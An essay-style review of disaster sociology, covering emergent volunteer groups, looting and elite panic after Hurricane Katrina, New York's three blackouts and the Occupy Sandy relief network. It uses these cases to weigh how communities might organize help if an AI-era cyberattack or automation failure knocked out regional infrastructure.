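# Self-organized community response in blackouts and disasters, and how it would fare in an AI-era infrastructure failure

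## Self-organized disaster response and the argument from past cases

Self-organized disaster response is the help that people in a disaster area give one another without waiting for government agencies or relief organizations to direct them. Neighbors dig survivors out of collapsed buildings, cook for strangers, compile lists of the missing, pass on messages and clear streets. Much of this happens in the first hours, when professional crews are still gathering or cannot reach the area.

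Rescue after earthquakes is the best-measured part of self-organized disaster response. *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response* (Twigg and Mosel, 2017) collects the figures. After the 1980 earthquake in southern Italy, researchers who studied seven settlements found that untrained survivors from the same village had saved 90 percent of the people rescued from collapsed buildings. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, locals freed between 60 and 90 percent of trapped people before the emergency services arrived, depending on the estimate. Locals save so many people mostly because a trapped person's chance of survival falls quickly, so a neighbor with bare hands can do more in the first hour than a well-equipped team can do the next day.

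Rescue from rubble suits untrained people unusually well, though, because everyone can see the need and meeting it takes mainly labor. A long power failure leaves most buildings standing, and the person in danger may be on an oxygen machine behind a closed apartment door. The Italian and Japanese figures show that neighbors act fast, but they are weaker evidence about how well neighbors find and meet needs that nobody can see from the street.

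### Where the research came from

Disaster sociology studies how people, organizations and communities behave before, during and after disasters, and why some groups suffer more than others. Peek, Wachtendorf and Meyer, in *Sociology of Disasters*, trace the field to Samuel Henry Prince, a Columbia University doctoral student who observed and interviewed people in Halifax, Nova Scotia, after a munitions ship exploded in the harbor in 1917. His 1920 dissertation already dealt with mutual aid, rumor and blame.

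Systematic work began about three decades later, with US military funding. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) reports that Cold War funders wanted to know whether a nuclear attack would cause public panic, mass demoralization and social breakdown. Nobody could observe such an attack, so university teams studied tornadoes, fires, plane crashes, train derailments and chemical releases instead. According to the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*, the key project ran at the University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center from 1950 to 1954. Its sponsors intended it to span several disciplines, but sociologists soon dominated it.

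The field teams found little of what the sponsors feared. Panic was rare, and frightened people mostly acted sensibly and helped one another. Once the military had its answer, it lost interest, and the National Academy of Sciences and the National Science Foundation took over the funding. In 1963 E. L. Quarantelli, who had worked on the Chicago project, founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University with Russell Dynes and J. Eugene Haas. The Center, now at the University of Delaware, sent interviewers to disaster sites with tape recorders, and much of what sociologists know about self-organized response comes from its files.

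Quarantelli's history of the field, *Disaster Studies* (1987), traces how the narrow practical questions it began with shaped what researchers emphasized and neglected. They favored sudden events with clear boundaries, which most resembled a bombed city, and paid less attention to famines and epidemics. The evidence is therefore strongest for disasters in which a damaged area is surrounded by undamaged ones.

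Disaster research began by reasoning from tornadoes to nuclear war, and because the war never came, nobody could check the inference. Anyone who reasons from past hurricanes to a future collapse of computer-run services is in the same position as those first researchers.

Later sociologists also came to distrust the optimism of the early findings, an outlook Kathleen Tierney called the "good news" frame. Peek and colleagues explain that researchers had adopted it partly to correct popular myths about looting and hysteria, and in doing so overlooked violence against women, discrimination against minorities, lasting mental illness, and recoveries that left poor people further behind. The finding that people help one another in the first days still holds, but a study of helpers alone will miss the people whom the help never reached.

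### Four kinds of organized response

Some help from outside the emergency services comes from existing groups. The Disaster Research Center sorted the organizations that respond to a disaster into four types, according to whether their tasks are old or new to them and whether their structure (who works with whom, and who takes direction from whom) is old or new.

| Type | Tasks | Structure | Everyday example |
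|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Old | Old | Police officers direct traffic around a flooded street |
| Expanding | Old | New | A small Red Cross chapter runs the shelters it had planned for, with hundreds of new volunteers |
| Extending | New | Old | A restaurant's staff cook free meals for people who have lost their homes |
| Emergent | New | New | Neighbors who have never worked together form a search party |

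The classification was still in use three decades later, when Webb (1999) drew on it to frame new research in *Individual and Organizational Response to Natural Disasters and Other Crisis Events*. Its main use is to separate cases that look alike to an observer. A restaurant that feeds flood victims already has a kitchen, a payroll and a manager, whereas ten strangers who decide to do the same have to settle who buys, who cooks and who makes decisions while people are hungry.

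An emergent group is one that did not exist before a disaster and forms to do a task that nobody else is doing. Forrest (1974), in *Structural Differentiation in Emergent Groups*, a report for the Center, studied five that formed during the 1970 brush fires in southern California, which burned 525,000 acres and left about 450 families homeless. Three collected food and clothing and gave them to fire victims. One gave exhausted firefighters meals, clean clothes and places to sleep in a Civil Defense building. In the fifth, architects, engineers and contractors volunteered to help with rebuilding.

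Such groups are hard for outsiders to work with. Twigg and Mosel note that members come and go, there is often little or no leadership, and some groups last only a few hours. An official who wants to pass on a warning or deliver a truckload of water may find no one to speak to. But their loose structure also lets these groups change what they do as soon as needs change, without asking permission.

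Emergent groups provide only part of the help that people give outside official channels. Relatives, congregations, sports clubs and mutual aid groups provide much of it through existing ties. Mutual aid groups are voluntary groups whose members both give and receive help, and they often predate the disaster. These and emergent groups are all informal networks.

### Convergence

Help also comes from outside the disaster area. In 1957 Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson called the mass movement of people, messages and supplies toward a disaster "convergence", and considered it close to universal. They sorted the people who come by motive into residents returning home, relatives anxious for news, helpers, the curious, and a small number of exploiters. Later researchers added people who come to cheer on the rescuers or to mourn the dead.

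Twigg and Mosel report that 30,000 to 40,000 unaffiliated volunteers came to the World Trade Center site after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that estimates of the number of volunteers in the months after the Kobe earthquake range from 630,000 to 1.4 million.

Fritz and Mathewson treated convergence as a problem for planners to control, and that view has held up fairly well for goods. Peek and colleagues mention that school district staff in Joplin, Missouri, were still sorting donations years after the 2011 tornado. Researchers now see the convergence of people less negatively, because they have found that many of those who come do necessary work.

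Convergence depends on places outside the disaster area that have people and goods to send and working roads to send them along. Such places exist in most disasters. Quarantelli reserved the term "catastrophe" for events so widespread that most local services fail and nearby places cannot send help.

### When new groups form

Most studies of emergent groups begin with a disaster in which such groups appeared, which makes it difficult to say what caused them. Forrest, for example, went to the California fires assuming that groups emerge when a crisis creates a need that existing organizations cannot or will not meet. He asked officials which needs were going unmet and followed the leads. This is a sensible way to find emergent groups, but it cannot show whether the same conditions sometimes produce none.

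The Center's comparison of five community crises, *Group Emergence in Community Crises* (1969), is valuable because it includes two crises in which no new groups formed, along with three in which they did. The study sorts the conditions that favor new groups into social-psychological, cultural and structural ones. Roughly, these concern how people see the situation, what their community expects of them, and how well its organizations and lines of authority are working. Five cases are too few to show which kind matters most, or whether a group can form when one of them is missing.

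Later work filled in the detail. Montano (2014), in *Formation and Lifespans of Emergent Recovery Groups in Post-Katrina New Orleans*, reviewed it and found conditions of two sorts. Some lie in the situation:

- The damage is severe, and needs outrun what local agencies can do.
- Organizations fail to share information or refuse to work together.
- Authority lapses, or people disagree about who holds it.
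- The community has little experience of disasters and has planned poorly, or had few organizations to begin with.

The other conditions are beliefs. The strongest is the belief that a need is going unmet, whatever the reason, and it is stronger still when people think the need is urgent. Based on the literature, we would expect more groups to form when a disaster produces more of these conditions.

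Almost everything on this list is a failure by someone else, which explains why people want to start a group but gives little indication of whether they can. Montano later interviewed the founders of twenty groups that had formed to help New Orleans and neighboring St. Bernard Parish recover. Each group needed someone to drive it, and these people brought time, money, skills and contacts. The same factors that helped a group form also helped it last. Recovery groups have longer to organize than search parties do, so these findings may apply less to the first night of a disaster.

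New groups also draw on existing social ties. Quarantelli (1987), in *Citizen Groups and Hazardous Waste*, studied citizen groups that formed outside the emergency period and found that these ties were crucial at the start. Social capital, the sociological term for the trust and ties through which people get help, varies greatly between neighborhoods.

According to the theory of emergent norms, which the National Research Council's *Facing Hazards and Disasters* (2006) applies to disaster warnings, people who face an uncertain danger first work out together what is happening and then agree on what to do. In the second tower of the World Trade Center, groups of office workers decided to leave after speaking with coworkers and family, although official announcements told them to stay. When people cannot reach those whose judgment they trust, they take longer to decide and act later. Losing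 phone service would therefore delay the formation of groups and also make their work harder once they had formed.

### From past disasters to an AI-era failure

These findings invite an argument about a kind of event that sociologists have not had the chance to study at length. Suppose that power, phones and other basic services failed over a wide area, either through an AI-enabled cyberattack, in which AI finds the weaknesses in computer systems, carries out the intrusion, or both, or through an automation failure, in which an automated service breaks down through error with no attacker involved. Would the people affected organize help as others have after storms and earthquakes? The case for saying yes has three premises:

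1. In past disasters people organized effective help without waiting for officials.
2. They could do so because they were willing to help, could pass messages, had neighbors with something to spare, and received supplies from outside.
3. An AI-era infrastructure failure would leave these four conditions in place.

If all three are true, there is good reason to expect effective self-organized help in such a failure too.

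The claim about past disasters has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is weaker on whether the responses were effective. Researchers have counted volunteers and, after earthquakes, rescues, but they have said much less about how many people needed help and got none. Twigg and Mosel add that most of the literature consists of individual case studies and that most of the cases come from a small number of richer countries.

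The four conditions are an inference from those cases, and they may not all be equally important. Some can substitute for others. Households with full pantries can wait longer for trucks, and people who can walk to one another's doors need phones less. So losing one condition might only slow a response, while losing two at once could stop it.

The prediction that the conditions would survive is the most open to doubt of the three premises. A wide failure of services would give people strong reasons to form groups, since needs would multiply while agencies struggled to coordinate. But if phones, payments and deliveries failed together, those groups would also lose much of what they work with. In past disasters, people have usually had both the reasons and the means to organize, because the damage was limited to one area and the region beyond it still worked.

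Four American disasters each strained one of the conditions. Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans in August 2005 after the city's flood defenses failed, and press reports of looting and violence cast doubt on whether residents were willing to help one another. Hurricane Sandy cut power in October 2012 in parts of New York and New Jersey where volunteers had come to rely on the internet to pass messages. In February 2021 a winter storm led the Texas grid operator to cut off power to millions of customers, so many people's nearest source of help was a neighbor who was also cold and without power. Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and all outside supplies had to reach the island by sea or air.

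## Panic, looting and mutual help: New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

When Hurricane Katrina came ashore on August 29, 2005, tens of thousands of people were still in New Orleans. After the flood they waited for rescue in the Superdome stadium, in the convention center, on highway overpasses and on roofs. For about a week, newspapers and television reported armed gangs, rapes and murders among them. If those reports were accurate, people in New Orleans lost their willingness to help each other, and the same might happen during a long outage in another poor city.

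### Panic, looting and taking necessities

Panic, in the popular sense, is fear so strong that people put their own safety above any regard for others. Clarke, in *Panic*, traces this idea partly to disaster films. Little behavior in disasters fits it. Tierney and colleagues point out that officials often see panic in people who are only looking for information, as many Americans were during the anthrax attacks of 2001. Officials also apply the word to people who evacuate from places outside the danger zone. Researchers first documented these evacuations after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Some of these people are cautious, and others do not fully understand or trust the warning.

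Looting is theft that takes advantage of a disaster, while taking necessities means using someone else's food, water or boat to get through the emergency, sometimes intending to return it. Barsky, Trainor and Torres (2006), in *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, tried to separate the two through 64 interviews in Louisiana and found that neither the public nor the police had an agreed way to tell them apart. An Amtrak police officer at the temporary jail for looters guessed that three-quarters of the cases involved things people needed to stay alive, while an evacuee guessed that four-fifths of looters took luxuries. Because one officer might arrest a person whom another would let go, any count of looting arrests partly reflects the officers' judgment.

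Looting itself comes in two patterns, which sociologists worked out by comparing disasters with the American riots of the 1960s.

| | Usual pattern in US disasters | Pattern in riots |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Secret | Open, even in front of police |
| Participants | A few individuals or small groups | Many people, including families |
| Neighbors' attitude | Condemnation | Approval |
| Targets | Whatever offers a chance | Chosen shops, such as liquor and grocery stores |

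According to Reason's *Nightmare in New Orleans*, Quarantelli said researchers knew of only four American disasters with the riot pattern: the 1977 New York blackout, St. Croix in the US Virgin Islands after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, the area around Homestead, Florida, after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and New Orleans after Katrina. So even the scholar best known for calling disaster looting rare accepted that New Orleans was an exception. The dispute is about how widespread the looting was and whether it crowded out mutual help.

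### What people improvised

Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006), in *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe*, studied how individuals and groups in Louisiana behaved in the first three weeks. They relied mainly on the Disaster Research Center's fieldwork, and added media reports and government documents. They concluded that helpful behavior, much of it improvised, was by far the main response. Their close analysis covered five groupings, and JoHo's *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe by Rodriguez et al. (2006)*, a study summary of the article, describes what each one did:

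- **Hotels.** Managers had stopped taking storm reservations, but cancelled flights stranded some guests, and employees arrived with families and pets. When food ran short, some guests took it from vending machines and nearby stores. The hotel chains sent food convoys, engineers and guards from other cities and arranged the guests' evacuation. Later the hotels housed federal employees and aid workers.
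- **Hospitals.** Staff expected about four days of disruption. Floodwater then ruined the food, water and fuel in the basements, and the generators ran dry. Nurses fanned patients to cool them, and people knocked down light poles on a parking garage roof so that helicopters could land.
- **Neighborhood groups.** Some friends who called themselves the Robin Hood Looters moved their families to safety, then stayed to rescue neighbors by boat, living on food from abandoned houses. They agreed to carry no weapons and to collect only survivors. Another group ran a shelter in a school, and expelled people who vandalized it.
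- **Rescue teams.** Firefighters and police divided the area into a grid, spray-painted codes on roads and buildings, and searched flooded houses from residents' boats.
- **The Joint Field Office.** Federal officials built the headquarters of their response in a shopping mall that had been closed for five years, where the electronic equipment led to power outages and fires.

Rodríguez and colleagues make a good case that organizations adapted. Their evidence about neighbors is weaker, because informal groups leave few records and the researchers found such groups in only about four neighborhoods. Hotel chains also had staff and food in cities that still worked, an advantage neighbors lacked. Money also helped private hospitals, which arranged helicopters and security early. Some had evacuated everyone while public hospitals were still waiting.

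### Boats, a clinic and a barricade

The volunteer boat rescues are the best-known way that residents helped one another. Wells, in *The Good Pirates of the Forgotten Bayous*, follows the Robin cousins of St. Bernard Parish, who rode out the hurricane on fishing boats they had built by hand and then had to save scores of people when the surge overran their harbor. Wooff draws on an oral history of Ronnie Barrilleaux, a home inspector from Baton Rouge, who followed the storm on television and joined the rescue after a friend called.

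The Robins needed no message because they were already on the water with the people who needed them, while Barrilleaux needed a television, a telephone and a passable road. If communications failed, rescuers like the Robins would still be there, but many rescuers from outside would never learn where to go.

Common Ground Relief, the most prominent volunteer organization to come out of the flood, began in Algiers, a New Orleans district across the Mississippi from the French Quarter. Its founders were Malik Rahim, Sharon Johnson and Scott Crow, an activist from Texas. Rahim had once belonged to the Black Panthers, the Black political organization of the 1960s and 1970s. According to The Rag Blog's *Battle of Algiers*, Crow had met Rahim in 2001 through Robert King, another former Panther, who had grown up with Rahim in Algiers. Rahim and Johnson had waited out the storm at Rahim's home, which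 did not flood and gave the new group a dry place to work.

Volunteers started a free clinic within days, and Common Dreams (2010) reported that it was still open five years later. Luft (2009), in *Beyond Disaster Exceptionalism*, found that organizers in New Orleans used what they had learned from Katrina before, during and after Hurricane Gustav in 2008.

Algiers also produced the strongest evidence against general solidarity. Common Dreams' *Katrina's Hidden Race War* (2008) describes attacks by armed white residents on Black men in Algiers Point, a mostly white enclave in a mostly Black district. The historian Lance Hill said its residents had a "siege mentality." The attackers, too, were neighbors who organized without officials. They had plenty of bonding social capital (trust among similar people) and used it to keep others out. Surveys on whether people helped their neighbors don't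 capture this, because the answers depend on whom respondents count as neighbors.

### From "civil unrest" to "war zone"

Tierney and colleagues examined how *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* covered survivors and the official response from August 29 to September 11, 2005. They looked for frames, the ready-made storylines into which reporters fit events. Early coverage used a "civil unrest" frame, which portrayed looters running wild as in a riot. As soldiers arrived, coverage shifted to a "war zone" frame, and reporters, officials and troops began to compare New Orleans with Iraq.

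Race shaped news coverage of Katrina. Captions in a widely circulated set of photographs described Black people as "looting" goods and white people as "finding" them. Berger (2020) argues in *Constructing crime framing disaster* that reporters without credible sources relied on rumor and helped create a racialized "looter class". In Berger's view, this made it easier for the state to respond to the flood with imprisonment instead of welfare or mutual aid.

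Officials acted on the same view of the city. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, had initially put search and rescue first, but on September 1 the *Post* reported that the mayor had ordered police to stop rescue work and focus on looters. Later, a thousand military police stormed the convention center, searched hundreds of evacuees for guns, drugs and alcohol, and sent them back inside to wait for buses. By September 13 more than 72,000 troops had deployed, the most for any natural disaster in US history.

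Tierney and colleagues argue that the decision to take police off rescue work directly affected whether stranded people survived. They add that curfews probably kept neighbors and relatives from helping one another, and that officials may have neglected churches and community groups. Fear also kept people in danger. One evacuee told Barsky and colleagues about staying in a flooded area because of news of looting, and leaving only when forced out by police.

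By the end of September, journalists were publicly criticizing their own coverage. Nobody had corroborated any of the reported rapes at the Superdome or the convention center, and the "stacks of bodies" there did not exist.

It is less clear that the press misled officials, because officials supplied some of the worst stories. *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades* (Sun, 2013) opens with the city police superintendent's claim that "little babies" were being raped in the Superdome. An availability cascade is a loop in which a claim becomes more believable each time someone repeats it. Here officials passed on rumors, reporters who could not get inside the shelters to check quoted them, and other officials took the reports as confirmation. How willing outsiders and officials were to help therefore depended on the accuracy of the reports they received, although the people inside may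 have been behaving well all along.

### Elite panic

Elite panic is officials' fear of public disorder that leads them to take harmful measures. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argue that elites fear the public will panic, that they cause panic, and that they sometimes panic themselves. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and the two most notorious episodes in New Orleans support it to different degrees.

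Gretna's police chief, Arthur Lawson, kept people from food, water and safety because he feared what they would do. Gretna is a small city across the Mississippi from downtown New Orleans. In the first days of September, armed police stopped people who were trying to leave New Orleans on foot over the bridge toward it. The best-known account comes from Larry Bradshaw and Lorrie Beth Slonsky, who had been attending a conference of emergency medical workers. A writer for Reason declined to vouch for it, but Lawson confirmed that the police had closed the bridge, saying that Gretna would otherwise have been looted and burned like New Orleans.

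Bradshaw and Slonsky wrote that everyone looked out for themselves while they had to fight for food and water. Once the group had a stolen water truck and some army rations that had fallen from another truck, its members organized cleaning, bedding, a toilet and food swaps. If that is typical, willingness to help depends partly on having supplies, and a shortage could reduce it.

The Danziger Bridge shootings are a less clear-cut example. On September 4, 2005, New Orleans police officers answering a radio call about gunfire shot six unarmed people on and near the bridge. They killed James Brissette, 17, and Ronald Madison, 40, who had a mental disability. Officers then fabricated evidence to justify the shooting. A federal jury convicted five officers in 2011. A judge threw out the verdicts in 2013 because prosecutors had posted anonymous comments online, and the five pleaded guilty in 2016.

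Officers who had spent a week hearing about armed gangs may well have expected to meet one, but fear cannot explain a cover-up that lasted for years. Van Brown (2026), in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*, lists the case among the abuses of a police department that was corrupt long before the flood. In 1993, for example, it disbanded its vice squad after allegations of theft. On that view, the storm removed what little oversight there was. The two explanations could both be true, but they call for different remedies. Better information for officials would help against panic, but it would do little about a force that already mistreated residents.

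### How much theft was there?

The case for widespread helping has weaknesses. Tierney and colleagues called their findings preliminary. They chose newspaper passages they judged typical, did not count frames, and wrote that nobody yet knew for certain what had happened in the city. The findings of Barsky and colleagues were also preliminary. They did their fieldwork from September 20 to 30 and found many of their interviewees through other interviewees. According to JoHo, the Center's researchers found almost nobody who admitted to looting or to having seen any. That is weak evidence that looting was rare, since few people confess to theft, and those who had taken food or boats did not regard it as looting.

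The "good news" outlook may also have shaped what researchers saw. Van Brown argues that Quarantelli and Dynes paid too much attention to consensus and too little to inequality and strain before a disaster. Some harms also happen where field teams can't see them. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, requests for temporary restraining orders rose by 50 percent in Santa Cruz.

The most serious challenge comes from crime records. *School Kids and Oil Rigs* (Frailing and Harper, 2010) used burglary as a stand-in for looting and compared Katrina with the hurricanes that hit New Orleans in 1947 and 1965. Burglary rates were significantly higher around Katrina, in both the month before the storm and the month after. Pinkerton, a security company, reports in *Hurricanes and Crime* that Frailing and Harper found an increase of almost 200 percent from the month before Katrina to the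 month after. *Property Crime in Disaster* (Frailing and Harper, 2017), which covers several disasters, found that burglary rises where the area was already poor and where no police or neighbors are left to watch over property.

These figures also have problems. Burglary includes breaking into a closed store for drinking water. The rate also depends on how many people remain in the city, and most residents had left. Van Brown notes that police filed nearly half of the looting complaints under a special code for property that might have been either stolen or lost in the storm.

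The figures suggesting that crime fell are no better. Barsky and colleagues compared 237 arrests at the temporary jail by September 28 with a 2004 average of 48.7 thefts and burglaries a day. But most thefts and burglaries never lead to an arrest, and the city was nearly empty. Theft probably rose relative to the number of people present. Constable (2008) argued in *Disaster mythology* that there was probably no looting "in the traditional sense", though the burglary records make that hard to maintain.

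Defenders of the view that people mostly helped one another can acknowledge the theft and point to survey evidence on violence. Brezina and Kaufman (2008), in *What Really Happened in New Orleans?*, analyzed a survey of 680 randomly selected evacuees, conducted from September 10 to 12, 2005. Most respondents reported no threat of violence, including most of those stranded at the two big shelters or on the roads. People who stayed through the storm were no more likely to report threats than people who left before it. A random sample of survivors, surveyed within two weeks, is much stronger evidence than newspaper reports or interviews with people whom researchers found by word of mouth.

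The survey covered violence and the police records cover property, so both can be right. A burglary in an empty shop hurts the owner but does not stop people on the next street from sharing food. Fear of violence would stop them, and that fear was far more common than violence itself. Quarantelli reached roughly the same conclusion in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. He wrote that looting did occur after Katrina, that this was unusual, and that helpful behavior was still "by far the norm".

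### New York's three blackouts

A blackout resembles a failure of computer-run services more than a flood does, because it leaves buildings and people mostly unharmed. New York City has had three large blackouts since 1965, with very different results.

On the night of July 13, 1977, lightning strikes shut down New York City's power system, and the lights did not fully return until the following day. People looted stores and set fires, and police made more than 3,700 arrests. Van Brown puts the cost to the city at 300 million dollars. On August 14, 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada, including New York, but the city saw no widespread violent or property crime. The 1965 blackout, which also covered a large region, was also calm, and the crime rate dropped.

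The size of the failure does not explain the difference, since the smallest of the three outages produced the disorder. Neither darkness alone nor the heat explains it, since 1977 and 2003 were both summer blackouts.

Van Brown explains the unrest during New York's 1977 blackout by strain, the criminological term for the pressure on people who cannot reach ordinary goals by legitimate means. Between 1969 and 1979, the share of New Yorkers below the poverty line rose from 14.5 to 20.2 percent, and the city lost half a million payroll jobs. In 1975 it nearly went bankrupt. The National Urban League, a civil rights organization, argued that disadvantaged people did not feel bound by rules that had never worked for them. Quarantelli similarly suggested that the events of 1977 were less a technological disaster than another riot that happened to start when the lights went out.

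Poverty alone cannot be the explanation, because by Van Brown's own account it stayed high through 1999. Other things had changed by 2003, above all crime. Van Brown's figures imply about 13 murders per 100,000 residents in 1969, and crime was even higher by 1977, but the murder rate was only 7 per 100,000 in 2004.

Opportunity is a competing explanation. According to routine activity theory, a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and no one guarding it. The 1977 blackout began at about 9:30 in the evening, when most shops had closed and their owners had gone home. The 1965 blackout began at about 5:30 in the afternoon and the 2003 one shortly after 4, when owners and staff were still there to protect their shops. The theory fits all three cases. Van Brown accepts that some disaster crime is opportunistic and recommends the theory for future research. But strain better explains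 why looters concentrated on poorer neighborhoods when the whole city was dark. Most likely both mattered, with strain determining where people looted and the hour determining how easily they could, but three blackouts are too few to separate the two effects.

If this is right, people would respond differently to the same outage in different places, largely because of conditions that existed before the power failed. Places with high crime, recent job losses and a police force that residents distrust would be at greatest risk, though even there most people would probably help. In a widespread failure of services, most cities might look calm and a few alarming, and those few would dominate the news.

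We can learn little about long outages from the New York cases, because each lasted about a day. St. Croix is more useful. Quarantelli, who went there three times, attributed the looting to four things: Hurricane Hugo had destroyed most of the buildings, government had stopped functioning, nobody knew when help would come, and the island already had much crime and resentment between rich and poor. An attack or automation failure that disabled communications would leave the buildings standing, but it could easily paralyze government and leave people unsure when help would come. Any existing resentment would remain.

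A failure of electronic payments would leave people unable to pay for necessities even when the shelves were full. How shops respond can decide the outcome. After a tropical storm struck Darwin, Australia, supermarkets let people take what they needed for free for nearly a month, according to Frailing and Harper's *Property Crime in Disaster*. The government later reimbursed the owners, and there were very few reports of hoarding.

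## Organizing volunteers over the internet: New York after Hurricane Sandy

Neighbors who are willing to help still have to find out who needs help and what kind. Hurricane Sandy tested how well they could do that over phones and the internet, which the storm damaged but did not destroy. It came ashore near Brigantine, New Jersey, on the evening of October 29, 2012. The AP-NORC Center's *Resilience in the Wake of Superstorm Sandy* (2020) draws on the center's spring 2013 interviews with 1,007 adults in affected parts of 16 New York and New Jersey counties. Two-thirds of them had lost power at home, typically for about a week. During the storm, 77 percent had used a cellphone to communicate, though 54 percent had had trouble with cell service.

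### From a protest movement to a relief network

Occupy Sandy was a volunteer relief network that grew out of Occupy Wall Street, a movement against income inequality that camped in a lower Manhattan park in the fall of 2011. *The Resilient Social Network* (Ambinder, Jennings et al., 2013), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the network began. Members of the movement had been discussing the storm on social media for a week, and on the night it hit they texted one another about starting a relief effort. Before sunrise a few of them drove to Red Hook, on the Brooklyn waterfront, with food and asked people what they needed. That evening they did the same in the Rockaways, a peninsula in Queens.

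They opened a Facebook page, a Twitter hashtag and an online donation account, hoping to raise a few hundred dollars or find 40 volunteers. By the day after landfall, they also had a website that listed shelters, drop-off points and ways to sign up. About a week after the storm, they had about 700 volunteers and were serving roughly 20,000 meals a day.

They could move this fast because the organizers already knew one another and had help from InterOccupy, a group that ran conference calls and web pages for Occupy groups in many cities and built their online hub. Ambinder and colleagues do not call Occupy Sandy an emergent group because members of such a group have no earlier ties. In the Disaster Research Center's classification, its core looks most like an extending organization, which has an old structure and new tasks, although newcomers soon diluted that core. The case is good evidence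 of what a network with established online habits can do, but weaker evidence of what strangers can do if they have to find one another after the phones fail.

### How the hubs worked

By Wednesday the donations had outgrown the space in Red Hook. Organizers called the pastor of St. Jacobi, a Lutheran church in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, and overnight it became the first main distribution hub. On Saturday they opened another in the Church of St. Luke and St. Matthew in Clinton Hill, also in Brooklyn, with a kitchen and a large operation for receiving volunteers. Smaller hubs followed in the Rockaways, Coney Island and Staten Island. Each one ran itself and coordinated with the others online when it could.

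A newcomer to a main hub could be at work in about 45 minutes. Greeters sent people inside, where they wrote their names on tape and entered their contact details, free hours and skills in a database. A short orientation covered unacceptable behavior and the difference between mutual aid and charity. Mutual aid meant talking with survivors as equals and asking what they and the people around them needed. Anyone who wanted to work in the damaged areas took another session for field workers or drivers. Partner groups later taught mold removal, demolition and basic electrical work.

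Established relief organizations usually ask for more, such as a background check or a minimum time commitment, and they lost volunteers in the first days because of it. The outage also helped recruiting. Many people came because they had no work to go to, no television and little gasoline.

Nobody was in charge of anybody else. Members who saw a need and could meet it did so without asking permission, and people gained influence by turning up repeatedly and getting things done. But a council of project representatives decided on grants in open meetings, where a proposal needed support from 85 percent of participating members. A project whose representative missed two meetings in a row lost its funding until further notice.

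### One request, from apartment to delivery

The table follows a hypothetical request for cleaning supplies and batteries, from a family in a flooded apartment in the Rockaways, through the tools that Ambinder and colleagues describe. It is a composite, because a single delivery would not have used every tool. Volunteers used some of the replacements in the last column. *Grassroots Relief* (Douglas, Klinenberg and Koslov, 2018), a working paper based on interviews, observation and official reports, describes the most important of these, the "bicycle brigades" that carried messages between hubs. The other replacements are the obvious ones.

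| Step | Tool | What it needed | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer learns of the need | A knock on the door and a paper worksheet, or a post on Facebook or Twitter | For the worksheet, a person who can reach the door; for the post, a charged phone and a signal | The worksheet works without power |
| The need reaches a hub | An internet phone hotline (Google Voice) or a group text message | Service at both ends | Bicycle messengers; radio |
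| The hub records it | Shared Google documents; from about the third week, Sahana, free software for managing relief | Power, internet and a volunteer who knows the system | A paper log, which other hubs cannot see |
| The hub finds the goods | Its own stock, or a wedding registry on Amazon | Internet, card payments, warehouses, couriers and donors elsewhere | Local shops that donate or sell on credit |
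| The hub finds a vehicle | A group text to people with cars; Mappler, an online map of gas stations that had run out of fuel or power | Phones, and users who report what they see | A notice board; bicycles for light loads |
| A driver delivers | A delivery slip printed from Sahana | A printer, gasoline and passable roads | A handwritten slip and a local guide |

The registry depended most on the world outside the city. Hubs were filling up with things nobody needed, so a small group of new volunteers put the missing items on an Amazon wedding registry without asking anyone. People across the country bought cleaning products, generators and heaters almost as quickly as the volunteers could list them. The registry brought in about $100,000 worth of supplies by November 11, and more than $700,000 worth within a month of the storm. Without the internet or card payments, volunteers would have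 had to rely on what was already in New York, and nothing in the last column of the table makes up for that.

Messages are easier to replace, but only in small numbers. One of the network's text groups reached 1,500 people at once, while a cyclist might be asked to visit five sites and report back. Volunteers turned to bicycles because cell service was poor and their radios did not work inside the big brick apartment buildings. Several times a week, cyclists from an advocacy group also carried supplies about 18 miles from a Brooklyn church to the Rockaways. They were often faster than cars for short trips on the peninsula.

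On streets without power, volunteers used posters, sticky notes and flyers. Organizers told Ambinder and colleagues that this worked very well alongside the digital tools. The combination mattered because posters could show residents where a hub was but gave the hub no information about what residents needed.

### Where the power was still on

The digital tools worked largely because the people running them were outside the worst-hit areas. Douglas and colleagues found that the big distribution sites were also outside these areas at first, in places where electricity and restored transit made coordination easier. In Red Hook, which also had a small community WiFi network, volunteers set up in the offices of the Red Hook Initiative, a youth charity in one of the few buildings there that had kept its power. For a time, a second team in London updated the Twitter feed when it was night in New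 York.

The failure was also partial. The Federal Communications Commission found that Sandy had knocked out about a quarter of cell and cable service across ten states. Losses were much higher in the hardest-hit places, and a deputy mayor estimated that the storm had taken down 95 percent of the telecommunications network in lower Manhattan. A volunteer who had no signal in the Rockaways could get one by crossing into Brooklyn. If an attack or automation failure took down the internet across a whole region, volunteers could not get a connection by traveling a short distance, and the hubs would be cut off along with the apartments.

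On the night of the storm, emergency phone lines were busy, so people trapped on roofs and in attics, or their relatives, wrote on Facebook to Nicole Malliotakis, a state assemblywoman from Staten Island. She and others passed the cases to the city's emergency managers, who sent crews. The city used social media mainly to broadcast. Official systems for hearing back from residents did much worse, and officials took several days to work out which households had lost power.

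### How many volunteers?

The best-known figure for Occupy Sandy is 60,000 volunteers, more than four times as many as the American Red Cross deployed. It is usually credited to the Homeland Security study by Ambinder and colleagues, but they took the 60,000 from two reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had published that summer. Ambinder and colleagues do not explain how FEMA counted or what it counted as a volunteer, and their wording varies from "an estimated 60,000" to "more than" and "as many as" that number.

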